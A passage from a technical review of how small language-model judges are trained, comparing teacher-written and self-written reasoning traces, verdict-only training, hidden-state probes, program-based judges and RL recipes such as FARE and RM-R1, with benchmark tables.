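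Neither measure checks whether the trace is correct. In the tweet example, the ordinary trace wrongly credited Answer A with highlighting "thankful", and that error would count as a key point just like a true observation. Both measures are also likely to rise with trace length. When GPT-4o had more crowd comparisons in its prompt, its traces generally became longer as well as more accurate.

Length alone probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's improvement. Telling it to write as long a trace as possible raised its average by only 0.4 points and lowered its JudgeBench score by 2.8. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a student on these deliberately long traces, so the distillation results can't separate the effect of longer traces from the effect of better ones. Longer traces could also hurt a student, because they leave the verdict with an even smaller share of the SFT loss.

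*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) instead ties quality to whether the reasoning is valid and grounded, and it lists mistaking a long trace for a good one as a common trap. The critiques people prefer may also differ from those that best help a model revise its answer. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), human evaluators preferred the critiques from one baseline method to those from two others, but all three led to revised answers of similar quality.

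### Other ways to enrich traces

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SRR-Judge*, cite the crowd experiment as evidence that richer traces produce better distilled judges, but their own study didn't vary the richness of the traces. They trained a 32B student to rate the steps of a web-searching model, after removing examples in which the teacher's ratings conflicted with whether the final answer was correct. The student's ratings predicted correctness better than those of its much larger teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1. This is better evidence for filtering than for richer traces. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a reasoning judge used as a source of reward needed access to a stronger judge's reasoning during training to be effective.

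Stronger prompting methods exist for hard questions. *RTLC* (2026) raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's JudgeBench accuracy from 64.6% to 78.6% without any training. A prompt inspired by learning by teaching added 9.4 points, a majority vote over ten attempts added 3.7, and having the model critique the attempts instead of counting votes added 0.9. Traces like these might make better training data, but the crowd experiment is a reason for caution because its student models did not reproduce GPT-4o's gains on the same benchmark.

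The closest follow-up is *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the crowd paper. The researchers rewrote ordinary traces in two ways. A "breadth" trace merges several independent judgments of the same pair, so it covers more criteria. A "depth" trace solves the problem first and then judges the answers against that solution. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 9,000 examples in four versions and divided the test items into questions of preference and questions of correctness.

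| Training traces | Preference | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 69.8 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 70.0 | 73.5 | 71.8 |

Training on only one kind of enriched trace made the student slightly worse overall than training on ordinary traces, while matching the kind of trace to the task made it better. Length doesn't explain this, because the breadth traces were the longest, averaging 711 tokens compared with 648 for the matched set.

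Two of the paper's examples show how the trade-off arises. On a question in Japanese about whether Afghanistan was a puppet of Pakistan, the depth trace focused on the history and missed that one answer was in English, while the breadth trace caught it. On a chemistry question, the breadth trace preferred a wrong answer because that answer discussed more of the options, while the depth trace found the mistake by working out the reaction first.

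Crowd comparison resembles the breadth method because it gathers observations from many comparisons. That may be why students trained with crowd comparison improved on HelpSteer2 but mostly not on JudgeBench. *Beyond Length Scaling* also found that a student did better when breadth traces kept only the criteria that came up most often across four judgments than when they kept all of them. Counting key points would rank the unfiltered traces higher.

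The benefit of matched traces also lasted through further training. The same study followed SFT with RL on 21,000 labelled pairs, rewarding only the verdict. On average across five standard benchmarks, the student trained on matched traces led the one trained on ordinary traces by 1.8 points after SFT (75.1 against 73.3) and by 2.5 points after RL (79.4 against 76.9).

Imitating human critiques has had mixed results. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used SFT to train two models on 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3. Gemma3-12B's average over seven benchmarks rose from 63.1 to 65.2, but Qwen3-4B's fell from 62.9 to 61.4.

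The same critiques were more useful as a source of things to check. Li and colleagues had a stronger model turn them into lists of the points that a good critique should make, then trained a helper model to write such lists for pairs that had no human critique. During RL, the judge wrote its own critiques and received a quality score for each:

q = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

Here *m* is the number of listed points the critique gets right, *u* the number it misses and *e* the number it gets wrong. A critique that gets three points right, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. Unlike a count of key points, this score penalises false statements more than omissions. The judge received the score as a bonus only when its verdict was correct, so it couldn't earn reward for a good critique followed by a wrong verdict.

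With the full method, Qwen3-4B reached 69.2 and Gemma3-12B reached 70.3, compared with 65.9 and 67.4 for RL that rewarded only the format and the verdict. The quality score isn't responsible for the whole difference, because the full method also has the judge retry pairs it got wrong, using the list of points as a guide. When Li and colleagues removed only the bonus, Gemma's average fell to about 68.2. In a separate check on Qwen3-4B, the full method's critiques agreed with human critiques more closely than those from other training methods, at a similar length. This is the clearest evidence that better critiques can make a better small judge. However, the judge learned by being rewarded for its own critiques, and training the same Qwen model to imitate the human ones had made it worse.

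## Does the small judge need the reasoning, or only the verdicts?

If copying critiques can make a small judge worse, it may be better to leave them out. A developer can train a judge on verdicts alone, and can separately choose to have it answer without reasoning first. A judge trained only on verdicts can still reason before it answers, and a model that normally reasons can skip that step.

One argument for traces is that they carry more information than verdicts. A label for the better of two answers holds at most one bit, while a trace can point to the line with the mistake. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that RL that rewards only the verdict leaves any written rationale unused and gives every token the same credit, including those where the judge chooses its criteria. Traces also let a model work in steps.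 In the coat example, a judge that answers at once has to apply both discounts before it writes anything, whereas a judge that writes a trace can put down £40 and continue from there. A person can also inspect a trace, although it may not show what determined the verdict.

The arguments against training on the reasoning are that traces take time and money to generate, that most of the SFT loss comes from their wording, and that a long trace has more places for an error that carries over into the verdict.

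### Prompted judges with and without reasoning

Qwen3 models can "think" before answering or skip that step, so researchers can compare the two modes in the same model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. They also tried other ways to help the non-thinking mode. These are the 4B model's scores, with the average computation relative to a plain verdict:

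| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven labelled examples in the prompt | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Thinking added about 10 points on average for less than twice the computation. The increase is modest because the judge has to read the question and both answers whether or not it thinks. Thinking made little difference on ordinary chat but added 19 points on reasoning. On safety, a rubric worked better than thinking. Safety labels follow a policy on what a model should refuse, and a judge can't work out that policy from the two answers. The 0.6B model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and safety with or without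 thinking, so thinking didn't make up for its lack of ability.

The 4B model also gave the same verdict in both orders more often with thinking (91.3%) than without it (83.4%). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy items but had mixed effects on hard ones.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate verdicts with verdicts given after reasoning, using Qwen3 models of up to 8B parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where the judge has to check intermediate steps. The two kinds of verdict usually agreed on factual recall. Reasoning lowered accuracy on some items by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Larger models had less to gain from reasoning because their immediate verdicts were already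 better. *Multi-Crit* (2025) found the same pattern in judges that handle images as well as text.

One large study seems to contradict these results on maths. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 small judges a question, the correct answer and a model's solution. It compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens with verdicts that followed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. On maths, the quick verdict was more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges that could do both. On general tasks, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

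Including the correct answer in the prompt probably explains the maths result. A judge given the answer "£36" only needs to check whether the solution ends in £36. The prompts also differed. The quick one told the judge to look only at the final answer, which alone determined the labels. A reasoning judge that rejected a correct answer because of faulty working would lose a point.

The same study found a case where reasoning made a judge easier to mislead. Adding an instruction to be strict lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini by about 1 point with quick verdicts and 12 points with reasoning, as it began to reject correct answers.

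The results for open-ended scoring were mixed. Phi-4-Reasoning's scores for MT-Bench conversations had a correlation of 0.57 with those of much larger LLMs, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary Phi-4. But when Laddha and colleagues compared the models' scores for summaries with human ratings, the ordinary Phi-4 had a slightly higher correlation (0.52 against 0.48).

### Training on verdicts alone

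Those judges had not been specially trained to judge. With training, a model might learn from labels what it would otherwise have to reason out. In the contract study by Nayakanti and colleagues, the student trained on verdicts beat the one trained on traces, though it also had more of the hard items. A developer can also use both kinds of example, as Xu and colleagues did when they included examples without critiques in their training mix.

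Verdicts are also much easier to collect from experts than complete reasoning traces. The 2026 project *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used a dataset in which an expert had rated critiques of arguments in areas such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. The dataset had few written comments.

Qwen 3.6-27B was asked to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The rating used is Σ *k* *p*ₖ, the average of the digits weighted by the probability *p*ₖ that the model assigns to each digit *k*, rather than the most likely digit. Computing it takes one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token, and no random sampling.

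For training, they turned each expert rating into a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on that rating, and minimised this loss:

L = −Σ *t*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *t*ₖ is the height of the curve at digit *k*, scaled so that the ten heights add up to 1. The loss therefore penalizes near misses less than large errors, which suits ratings that are uncertain. Training on the average alone would have let the model produce a 4.5 by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

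Before training, Qwen ranked critiques almost as well without reasoning as with it. Its ranking error, a weighted measure of how often it put two critiques in the wrong order, was 0.100 with reasoning and 0.108 without. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose more, from 0.050 with reasoning to 0.065 without. Training Qwen on a few hundred critiques closed about half the gap between it and Opus with reasoning, averaged over five ways of splitting the data. On one of those splits, Qwen's error was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three epochs (passes through the data), and 0.053 after 12.

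Most of the improvement was on bad critiques written by models. On one test split, the untrained judge gave 29% of the worst model-written critiques a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, but only 10% of the worst human-written ones. After training, both figures were zero. The judge might have learned to mark down the style of model-written text, so the researchers tested it on reworded critiques and Mandarin translations. The improvement survived rewording, so it didn't depend on exact phrasing. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits, but longer training greatly improved its Mandarin results on the split where the researchers tried it. Part of the gain could still come from a cue that survives rewording and translation, such as how a critique is organised.

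Label-only training can fail badly when such a cue exists. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained two Qwen models to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong, computing the loss only on the answer. Both found the right step in at least 310 of 311 new records. When the researchers changed another part of the records and left the faulty step alone, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Before training, the same change had lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 points. The experiment didn't train a student on traces, so it doesn't show whether traces would have prevented the drop.

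A verdict can carry more information if it is a probability instead of a single choice. Demir (2026) tested this on legal citations in *Commit or Abstain?*. Given a passage from a court opinion, the model had to pick which of five holdings (legal rulings) the passage cited, or answer that none fitted. The teacher was Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option and writes no text. Demir trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 items, one to match Jev's probabilities and the other to match the correct answers.

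| Model | Accuracy | Picked a holding when none fitted | Answered "none" when one fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Jev | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev's student nearly matched its teacher in accuracy and in how often it answered "none". That caution has some value, since a wrong citation can do more harm than a missing one. But the quality of the labels mattered more than their detail. A student trained on the correct answers did 11 points better, even though each answer gave only one option and no measure of doubt.

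### Reading the verdict from inside the model

A model may hold information about an answer's quality that its written verdict doesn't reflect. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with science questions, each with a rubric of 6 to 11 weighted criteria. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and GPT-4o's decisions served as the labels.

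They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer of the network. The model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and the probe computes:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state at the last token, and *p* is the probability that the answer meets the criterion. Training sets only *w* and *b* and leaves the language model unchanged. The science results below are macro-F1 scores, which average performance on met and unmet criteria so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. The second column gives weighted accuracy on a set of general questions.

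| Method, using Qwen3-1.7B | Science | General |
|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 0.443 | 0.518 |
| Probability of "Yes" against "No" | 0.449 | 0.766 |
| Probe | 0.835 | 0.875 |
| Written verdict after fine-tuning on labels | 0.708 | 0.902 |

The untrained model's written verdicts were far too generous. In 33.7% of the science decisions, the model wrote that a criterion was met when GPT-4o had marked it as unmet, compared with 6.7% for the probe. For example, one answer said only that stars release energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, but the model wrote that it met the criterion of explaining that fusion converts mass into energy.

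The prompt for the written verdict forbade any explanation, so the gap between 0.443 and 0.835 isn't evidence against reasoning. The probe had also learned from labels, while the written judge had not. Fine-tuning the written judge on labels closed about two-thirds of the gap on the science questions and put it ahead of the probe on the general ones. Still, the probe reached 0.805 with only 100 training questions.

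Xie and colleagues then used the probe as a reward for RL. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote four answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. An answer's reward was the weighted average of the probe's probabilities across the rubric. On 100 new questions, the policy's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. When the reward came from an 8B judge that wrote its verdicts, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long (25.0 hours against 2.3). The complete training run took only 1.26 times as long, because judging ran in parallel and the other steps required the same work with either judge.

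The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap widely (0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662), so the saving in time is better established than the gain in quality. GPT-4o also graded the final answers, which may have favored the probe, because the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels and the 8B judge was not. An 8B probe matched those labels more closely, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.506, so a more accurate probe did not make a better reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* also found large differences between reasoning and non-reasoning judges used as rewards.

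One advantage of probabilities over pass-or-fail verdicts in this kind of RL is that finer scores produce fewer ties. If all four answers get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), ratings from 0 to 10 led to a better policy than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 matched comparisons.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested probes on a much wider range of judges. They started with LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial items pair a good answer with a worse one that looks better. Across 50 judges, the verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while probes on the same models reached 84.6%. But always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these items, so a probe could do well just by measuring length. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight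 other surface features, the probes reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

The advantage depended heavily on the benchmark. In this table, the second column shows how well a classifier that used only length could predict the label, and the verdicts combine both orders:

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
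| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench Human | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |

Probes helped most where surface features had skewed the verdict. They barely helped on JudgeBench, where the judge has to find an error. A probe can only recover what the model has already computed, and a model that answers without working through the problem may never have found the error.

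On two rubric benchmarks in Indian languages, probes were not clearly better than the judge's own scores, which seems to conflict with the science results. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that a probe helps when the error arises as the model turns its internal state into an output. The 1.7B judge's tendency to approve too much fits that description.

Probes beat fine-tuning in one comparison and lost in another. With the same 3,349 human labels, a probe on a 24B judge scored 75.3% and full fine-tuning scored 65.9%, but the researchers hadn't adjusted the fine-tuning settings. In the other comparison, also with equal numbers of labels, the probe averaged 63.4% and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, averaged 72.4%.

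Probe verdicts can also serve as training labels for an answering model. On LLMBar, a small model trained by DPO on the judge's written verdicts picked the better answer 46.3% of the time. With the probe's labels it reached 78.7%, close to the 82.5% from human labels. The test had only 80 items, however. On RewardBench 2, where the written verdicts were already good training labels, switching to the probe's labels added only 1 to 3 points.

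### Turning the judge into a program

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) removed the language model from most judgments. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs, each scoring an answer by one of ten rubrics. A program for logical coherence, for example, might check whether the vocabulary drifts from one part of the answer to the next.

The system, PAJAMA, scales each program's scores to between 0 and 1 and subtracts one answer's score from the other's. The program votes for the higher-scoring answer if the difference exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. PAJAMA keeps the programs that do best on 500 labelled examples and gives more weight to those that seem more reliable, based on how the programs agree and disagree with one another.

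Fewer than 20 programs per dataset averaged 78.1% accuracy across five datasets, about the same as a 13B LLM judge, and ran 47 times faster. GPT-5 with thinking reached 85.7%. Sending uncertain pairs to an LLM helped further. With a 7B judge, the combination was 5 points more accurate than that judge alone and 2.9 times as fast.

The programs are easy to inspect and change. They have no position bias, because they score each answer separately. When Huang and colleagues found that bullet points and headings were changing verdicts, a coding agent deleted the bonuses the programs gave for that formatting. Adding the formatting to an answer then changed 13.7% of verdicts, down from 23.1%. But the formatted answer won slightly more often than before (53.3%, up from 48.9%), so the edit didn't remove the bias.

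The programs also produced cheap training labels. Writing the programs cost about $7, whereas having GPT-4 label 20,000 pairs cost about $300 to $360. Reward models trained on the programs' labels scored 55.8% and 61.6% on RewardBench, about 4 points more than those trained on GPT-4's labels. All of these scores are low, since guessing gets 50%. On new items from the training datasets, the models trained on GPT-4's labels did better, by 5 and 7 points.

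### Which tasks need reasoning

A small judge can learn from verdicts alone when it has a clear standard to apply, such as a reference answer to compare against in maths, a written policy in safety, or a list of specific criteria for a science answer. It can also learn an unwritten standard from expert labels, as in the conceptual-reasoning project. For these tasks, a judge trained only on verdicts is the sensible first choice, provided its developer checks that irrelevant details don't affect its verdicts.

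Reasoning is worth the extra computation when the judge has to work out something the prompt doesn't contain, such as whether a proof holds or a piece of code runs correctly. Thinking gave the 4B Qwen3 model its largest gain on RewardBench's reasoning section, while probes barely improved on JudgeBench. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues handle a mixture of tasks by training a router to choose between judging with and without reasoning within a fixed budget.

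## Should the traces come from a stronger model or from the student itself?

A stronger teacher judges more items correctly and notices more about each answer, but its traces read very differently from the student's, and after training the student has to work from its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason to avoid teachers. Training on the student's own traces avoids the mismatch, but the student can only produce correct traces for items it sometimes judges correctly.

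Some arithmetic shows what self-written traces can do. Suppose a model judges an item correctly with probability *p*, and verdict filtering discards its wrong attempts. A model that then fits the surviving traces perfectly has this distribution:

π_new(*y*|*x*) = π(*y*|*x*) / *p* if *y* ends in the correct verdict, and 0 otherwise

If the student's probability *p* of reaching the correct verdict on an item is 0.9, each correct trace becomes only 11% more likely. If *p* is 0.25, each becomes four times as likely, and if *p* is 0, the item drops out. All correct traces for an item become more likely by the same factor, so the filter doesn't favour careful reasoning over a lucky guess. Whether the student also improves on new items depends on how well it generalises from the training items.

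### Judges that learn from their own traces

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a 70B Llama 3 judge without human preference labels. For each of about 20,600 user requests, another model, Mixtral, wrote a good answer, then wrote a slightly different request and answered that. The second answer was well written but missed the original request, so it served as the worse answer in the pair. The judge evaluated each pair 15 times. The researchers kept one correct trace per pair, retrained the original Llama on these traces, and had the new judge write the traces for the next round.

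Five rounds raised the RewardBench score from 75.4 to 88.3. But Mixtral also wrote the traces for the first round, which produced 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained, so only the last 4.4 came from Llama's own traces. The score on difficult chat rose from 58.9 to 84.2, while the reasoning score rose only from 78.5 to 81.0 and agreement with human votes on MT-Bench only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Part of the reason for this difference is probably that the rejected answers in the training pairs were written for a different request, so a judge could reject them without finding any errors in them.

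Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, also trained on incorrect judgments. To train their judge, Con-J, from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, they had the model judge each labelled pair of answers eight times. They then paired correct judgments with incorrect ones and trained on these pairs with DPO, plus a small SFT term. Repeated sampling yields no such pairs when all eight verdicts agree, so they also made pairs by telling the model that one answer was better, having it write a judgment to match, and doing the same for the other answer.

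| Training | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on its own correct traces | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| DPO with hints | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

SFT added less than 2 points on each test, while the full method added between 8 and 22. Ye and colleagues explain the difference with an example. The sentence "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" is correct for some pairs, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for others. A model that imitates both can learn the shared wording without learning when each sentence applies, whereas DPO trains it to prefer the correct sentence over the incorrect one for the same pair.

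The drawback of the hints is that the model writes its trace to justify an answer it was given, so the trace passes the verdict filter whether or not the reasoning would have led to that answer.

Self-written traces may also protect a judge from flaws in its labels. In a separate test on maths, Ye and colleagues made the better answer in every training pair wordier, so a judge could learn to prefer longer answers. On test pairs where the better answer was shorter, a judge trained to write rationales got 58.7% right, against 47.1% for one trained without them. They argue that the rationale absorbs part of the bias, so less of it acts directly on the verdict.

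*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes EvalPlanner, which splits each trace into a plan and its execution. The model first writes a plan for judging answers to the request, without seeing the answers, then follows it on the actual pair. For each pair, Saha and colleagues sampled five plans and eight executions of each plan, four with the answers in each order. They trained the model with SFT on one correct trace per item, followed by two rounds of DPO.

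A smaller experiment with 2,500 maths questions tested the stages separately. Llama 3.1 70B scored 84.0 on RewardBench before training, 86.2 after training on verdicts alone, 86.8 after SFT on its own traces, and 90.5 after DPO. SFT on traces therefore beat training on verdicts alone by only 0.6 points, while DPO, which trains the model to prefer good traces over bad ones, added another 3.7. RISE-Judge showed a similar pattern with SFT traces written by GPT-4o, so contrasting good and bad traces may matter more than which model wrote the SFT traces.

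Fresh traces also helped. EvalPlanner scored 92.5 when Saha and colleagues used all 22,000 pairs in a single round of DPO, and 93.9 when they trained on 5,000 pairs first and had the improved model write the traces for the other 17,000. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to find errors, the gain depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1 went from 50.3 to 50.9, and Llama 3.3 from 48.6 to 56.6.

### FARE: self-written traces at scale

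SFT had a small effect in these studies, so it is surprising that Xu and colleagues at Salesforce improved their starting models using only SFT on self-written traces. They trained their judges, called FARE, on far more data and with many more updates.

The training set has 2.5 million examples of five tasks: choosing between two answers, finding the first wrong step in a solution, checking an answer against a reference, checking an answer without a reference, and giving a score. About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets. For most of the rest, the researchers had twelve models answer questions with known solutions, up to 20 times per question, and paired right answers with wrong ones. For tool use, they inserted errors, such as an extra argument, into correct function calls.

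The researchers trained the 8B judge in batches of 50,000 examples (about 50 rounds) and the 20B judge in batches of 250,000 (about 10 rounds). In each round, the current judge made four attempts at each item, and verdict filtering kept at most one. The researchers then updated that same judge on the kept attempts before moving on to unseen items, whereas Self-Taught Evaluators restarted from the original model each round. Four attempts per item add up to about 10 million judgments across the dataset, but the model that writes them is small.

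They deleted the critique from 40% of the surviving traces for the 8B judge and 60% for the 20B judge, leaving only the verdict, so that the critique's wording wouldn't dominate the loss. They also sorted each batch from easiest to hardest, starting with items the judge had got right in all four attempts.

The 20B judge started from gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The 8B judge did have a teacher at first. Xu and colleagues found the released Qwen3-8B hard to train further, so they trained the Base version for one round on filtered traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table compares both judges with their starting points and larger models. ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first error in a maths solution, and When2Call tests whether it can tell when a model should use a tool. The JudgeBench and When2Call scores are consistent accuracy.

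| Model | JudgeBench | ProcessBench | When2Call | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base after the teacher's traces | 48.3 | 38.3 | 59.7 | 78.1 |
| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 63.5 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-8B as released | 52.3 | 56.7 | 64.8 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.4 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 84.4 | 76.7 | 90.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.3 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 75.8 | 93.8 |

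FARE-8B gained 7.4 points on JudgeBench over its starting point, but only 3.4 over the publicly available Qwen3-8B. FARE-20B gained 4.9 points and remained 6 points behind gpt-oss-120B, which had no judge training. The improvements were much larger on finding wrong steps and on tool use, which ordinary chat training covers less. FARE's When2Call scores are somewhat inflated because the training data included pairs from the same project. Both judges also became less sensitive to the order of the answers. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped rose from 72.6% to 82.3% for the 8B judge and from 77.8% to 82.9% for the 20B judge.

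In the appendix's tests of the recipe, varying the share of examples without critiques from 30% to 70% changed either model's average score on pairs by less than 2 points. Sorting by difficulty made almost no difference on pairs, but raised the 8B judge's ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0.

FARE-8B did better when told to skip the critique, scoring 60.0 instead of 55.7 on JudgeBench and averaging 69.2 instead of 66.0 across five benchmarks of answer pairs. FARE-20B did worse without its reasoning, falling from 64.3 to 62.0 on JudgeBench and from 84.4 to 73.3 on ProcessBench. Xu and colleagues didn't train a version on verdicts alone, so the 8B judge might have learned as much without any traces. They also didn't train a version entirely on a teacher's traces, so their results show that self-written traces can be enough, but not that they are better than a teacher's.

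In another test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten answers to each problem in a maths benchmark and a judge picked one. A single answer from Llama was right 24.7% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 53.5%. FARE-20B reached 50.8% and FARE-8B 35.7%. With a prompt that asked for a critique, FARE-20B scored 49.9% and gpt-oss-20B 29.8%, so training made a far greater difference here than on JudgeBench. A weak judge can make a strong model's results worse. On CHAMP, another maths benchmark, using FARE-8B to pick answers lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score from 75.2% to 70.0%.

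In the other test, FARE-20B checked a 7B model's answers against a reference during RL training. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 45.2, but RL would have helped with any reasonable checker. Training with a program that simply matched text gave an average of about 39.6, inferred from the report that FARE's result was 14.1% higher in relative terms. Roughly half of the 11-point gain therefore came from using FARE instead of text matching.

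### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

RL also uses the student's own traces, but it doesn't throw the wrong ones away. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of judgments for each item and compares each reward *r* with the group's average μ and standard deviation σ:

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

If two of eight judgments are correct and a correct judgment earns a reward of 1, the correct ones each get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the correct judgments more likely and the wrong ones less likely. SFT would have kept one trace and ignored the other seven.

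JudgeLRM offers only suggestive evidence that SFT helps least where judging takes the most reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared a 7B model's results across five subject areas of PandaLM's human-labelled test. With only five points, a trend this strong (R² = 0.53) would appear by chance about one time in six. The advantage of RL over SFT grew with the share of reasoning items, and that trend was much tighter (R² = 0.95).

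Overall, the 7B model agreed with the human labels on 64.0% of items before training, 73.6% after SFT and 78.3% after RL. The SFT and RL versions were both trained on the JudgeLM dataset, whose examples give the scores before the reasons, but the RL version had to reason before scoring. The 4.7-point gap between them may come partly from this difference in order, not only from RL.

A developer can also train a judge on a teacher's traces and then use RL. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain why the better answer in each pair was better, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 8,700 of these explanations. They then trained it with RL, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They compared this with RL alone under increasingly helpful prompts. The best prompt told the judge to identify the task type, then write a rubric for a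 chat task or solve the problem itself for a reasoning task.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8 |
| RL | 89.5 |
| RL, with a rubric prompt | 90.1 |
| RL, with a rubric prompt that depends on the task | 90.8 |
| Teacher's traces, then RL with the same prompt | 91.4 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, which differ by 0.6 points, although the paper concludes that RL alone is insufficient. Better prompts had already added 1.3 points. The teacher's traces raised the ordinary chat score from 92.3 to 95.3 and slightly lowered the reasoning score, from 96.3 to 95.2. The traces may matter more for stability. In a 14B version trained by RL alone, the reward dropped sharply near the end of training, while the version that started with a teacher's traces improved smoothly.

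Training on the same explanations worked better than training on verdicts alone. After SFT on about 9,000 examples, with no RL, the student trained on explanations averaged 79.2 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 76.6 for the one trained only on verdicts. Most of the difference came from RMB (72.0 against 66.9), and there was almost none on RewardBench.

Other recipes also put a short stage of imitation before RL. *Think-J* (Huang, He et al., 2025) used a small curated set of examples to teach the model how to think about a judgment, then improved its traces by RL. DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B judge from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), made modest gains from RL, going from 84.5 to 86.0 on RewardBench and from 67.0 to 69.0 on RMB, according to scores listed in the RM-R1 paper. Voting over 32 of its judgments also improved its results, to about the level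 of a 671B model trained for the same job.

Meta's J1 trains a judge with RL on tasks with and without checkable answers, both converted into pairs of answers in which the better one is known. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *J1* that the judge learned to outline criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck its work. In the figures Xu and colleagues collected, J1 scored 42.0 on JudgeBench at 8B and 60.0 at 70B, compared with 30.2 and 56.6 for EvalPlanner. That favours RL over rounds of DPO, although the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. FARE-8B scored 55.7 with plain SFT, which suggests that the data and the starting model can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

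None of these studies trained matching students on teacher-written and self-written traces for the same items, so they don't settle which source is better. The evidence does support using both, with a few thousand teacher traces first teaching the student the format and how to approach the task, and the student then learning from its own attempts. A student that already judges reasonably well can probably skip the first stage. How such judges compare when another model trains on their rewards is a separate question.

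### A teacher that marks the student's traces

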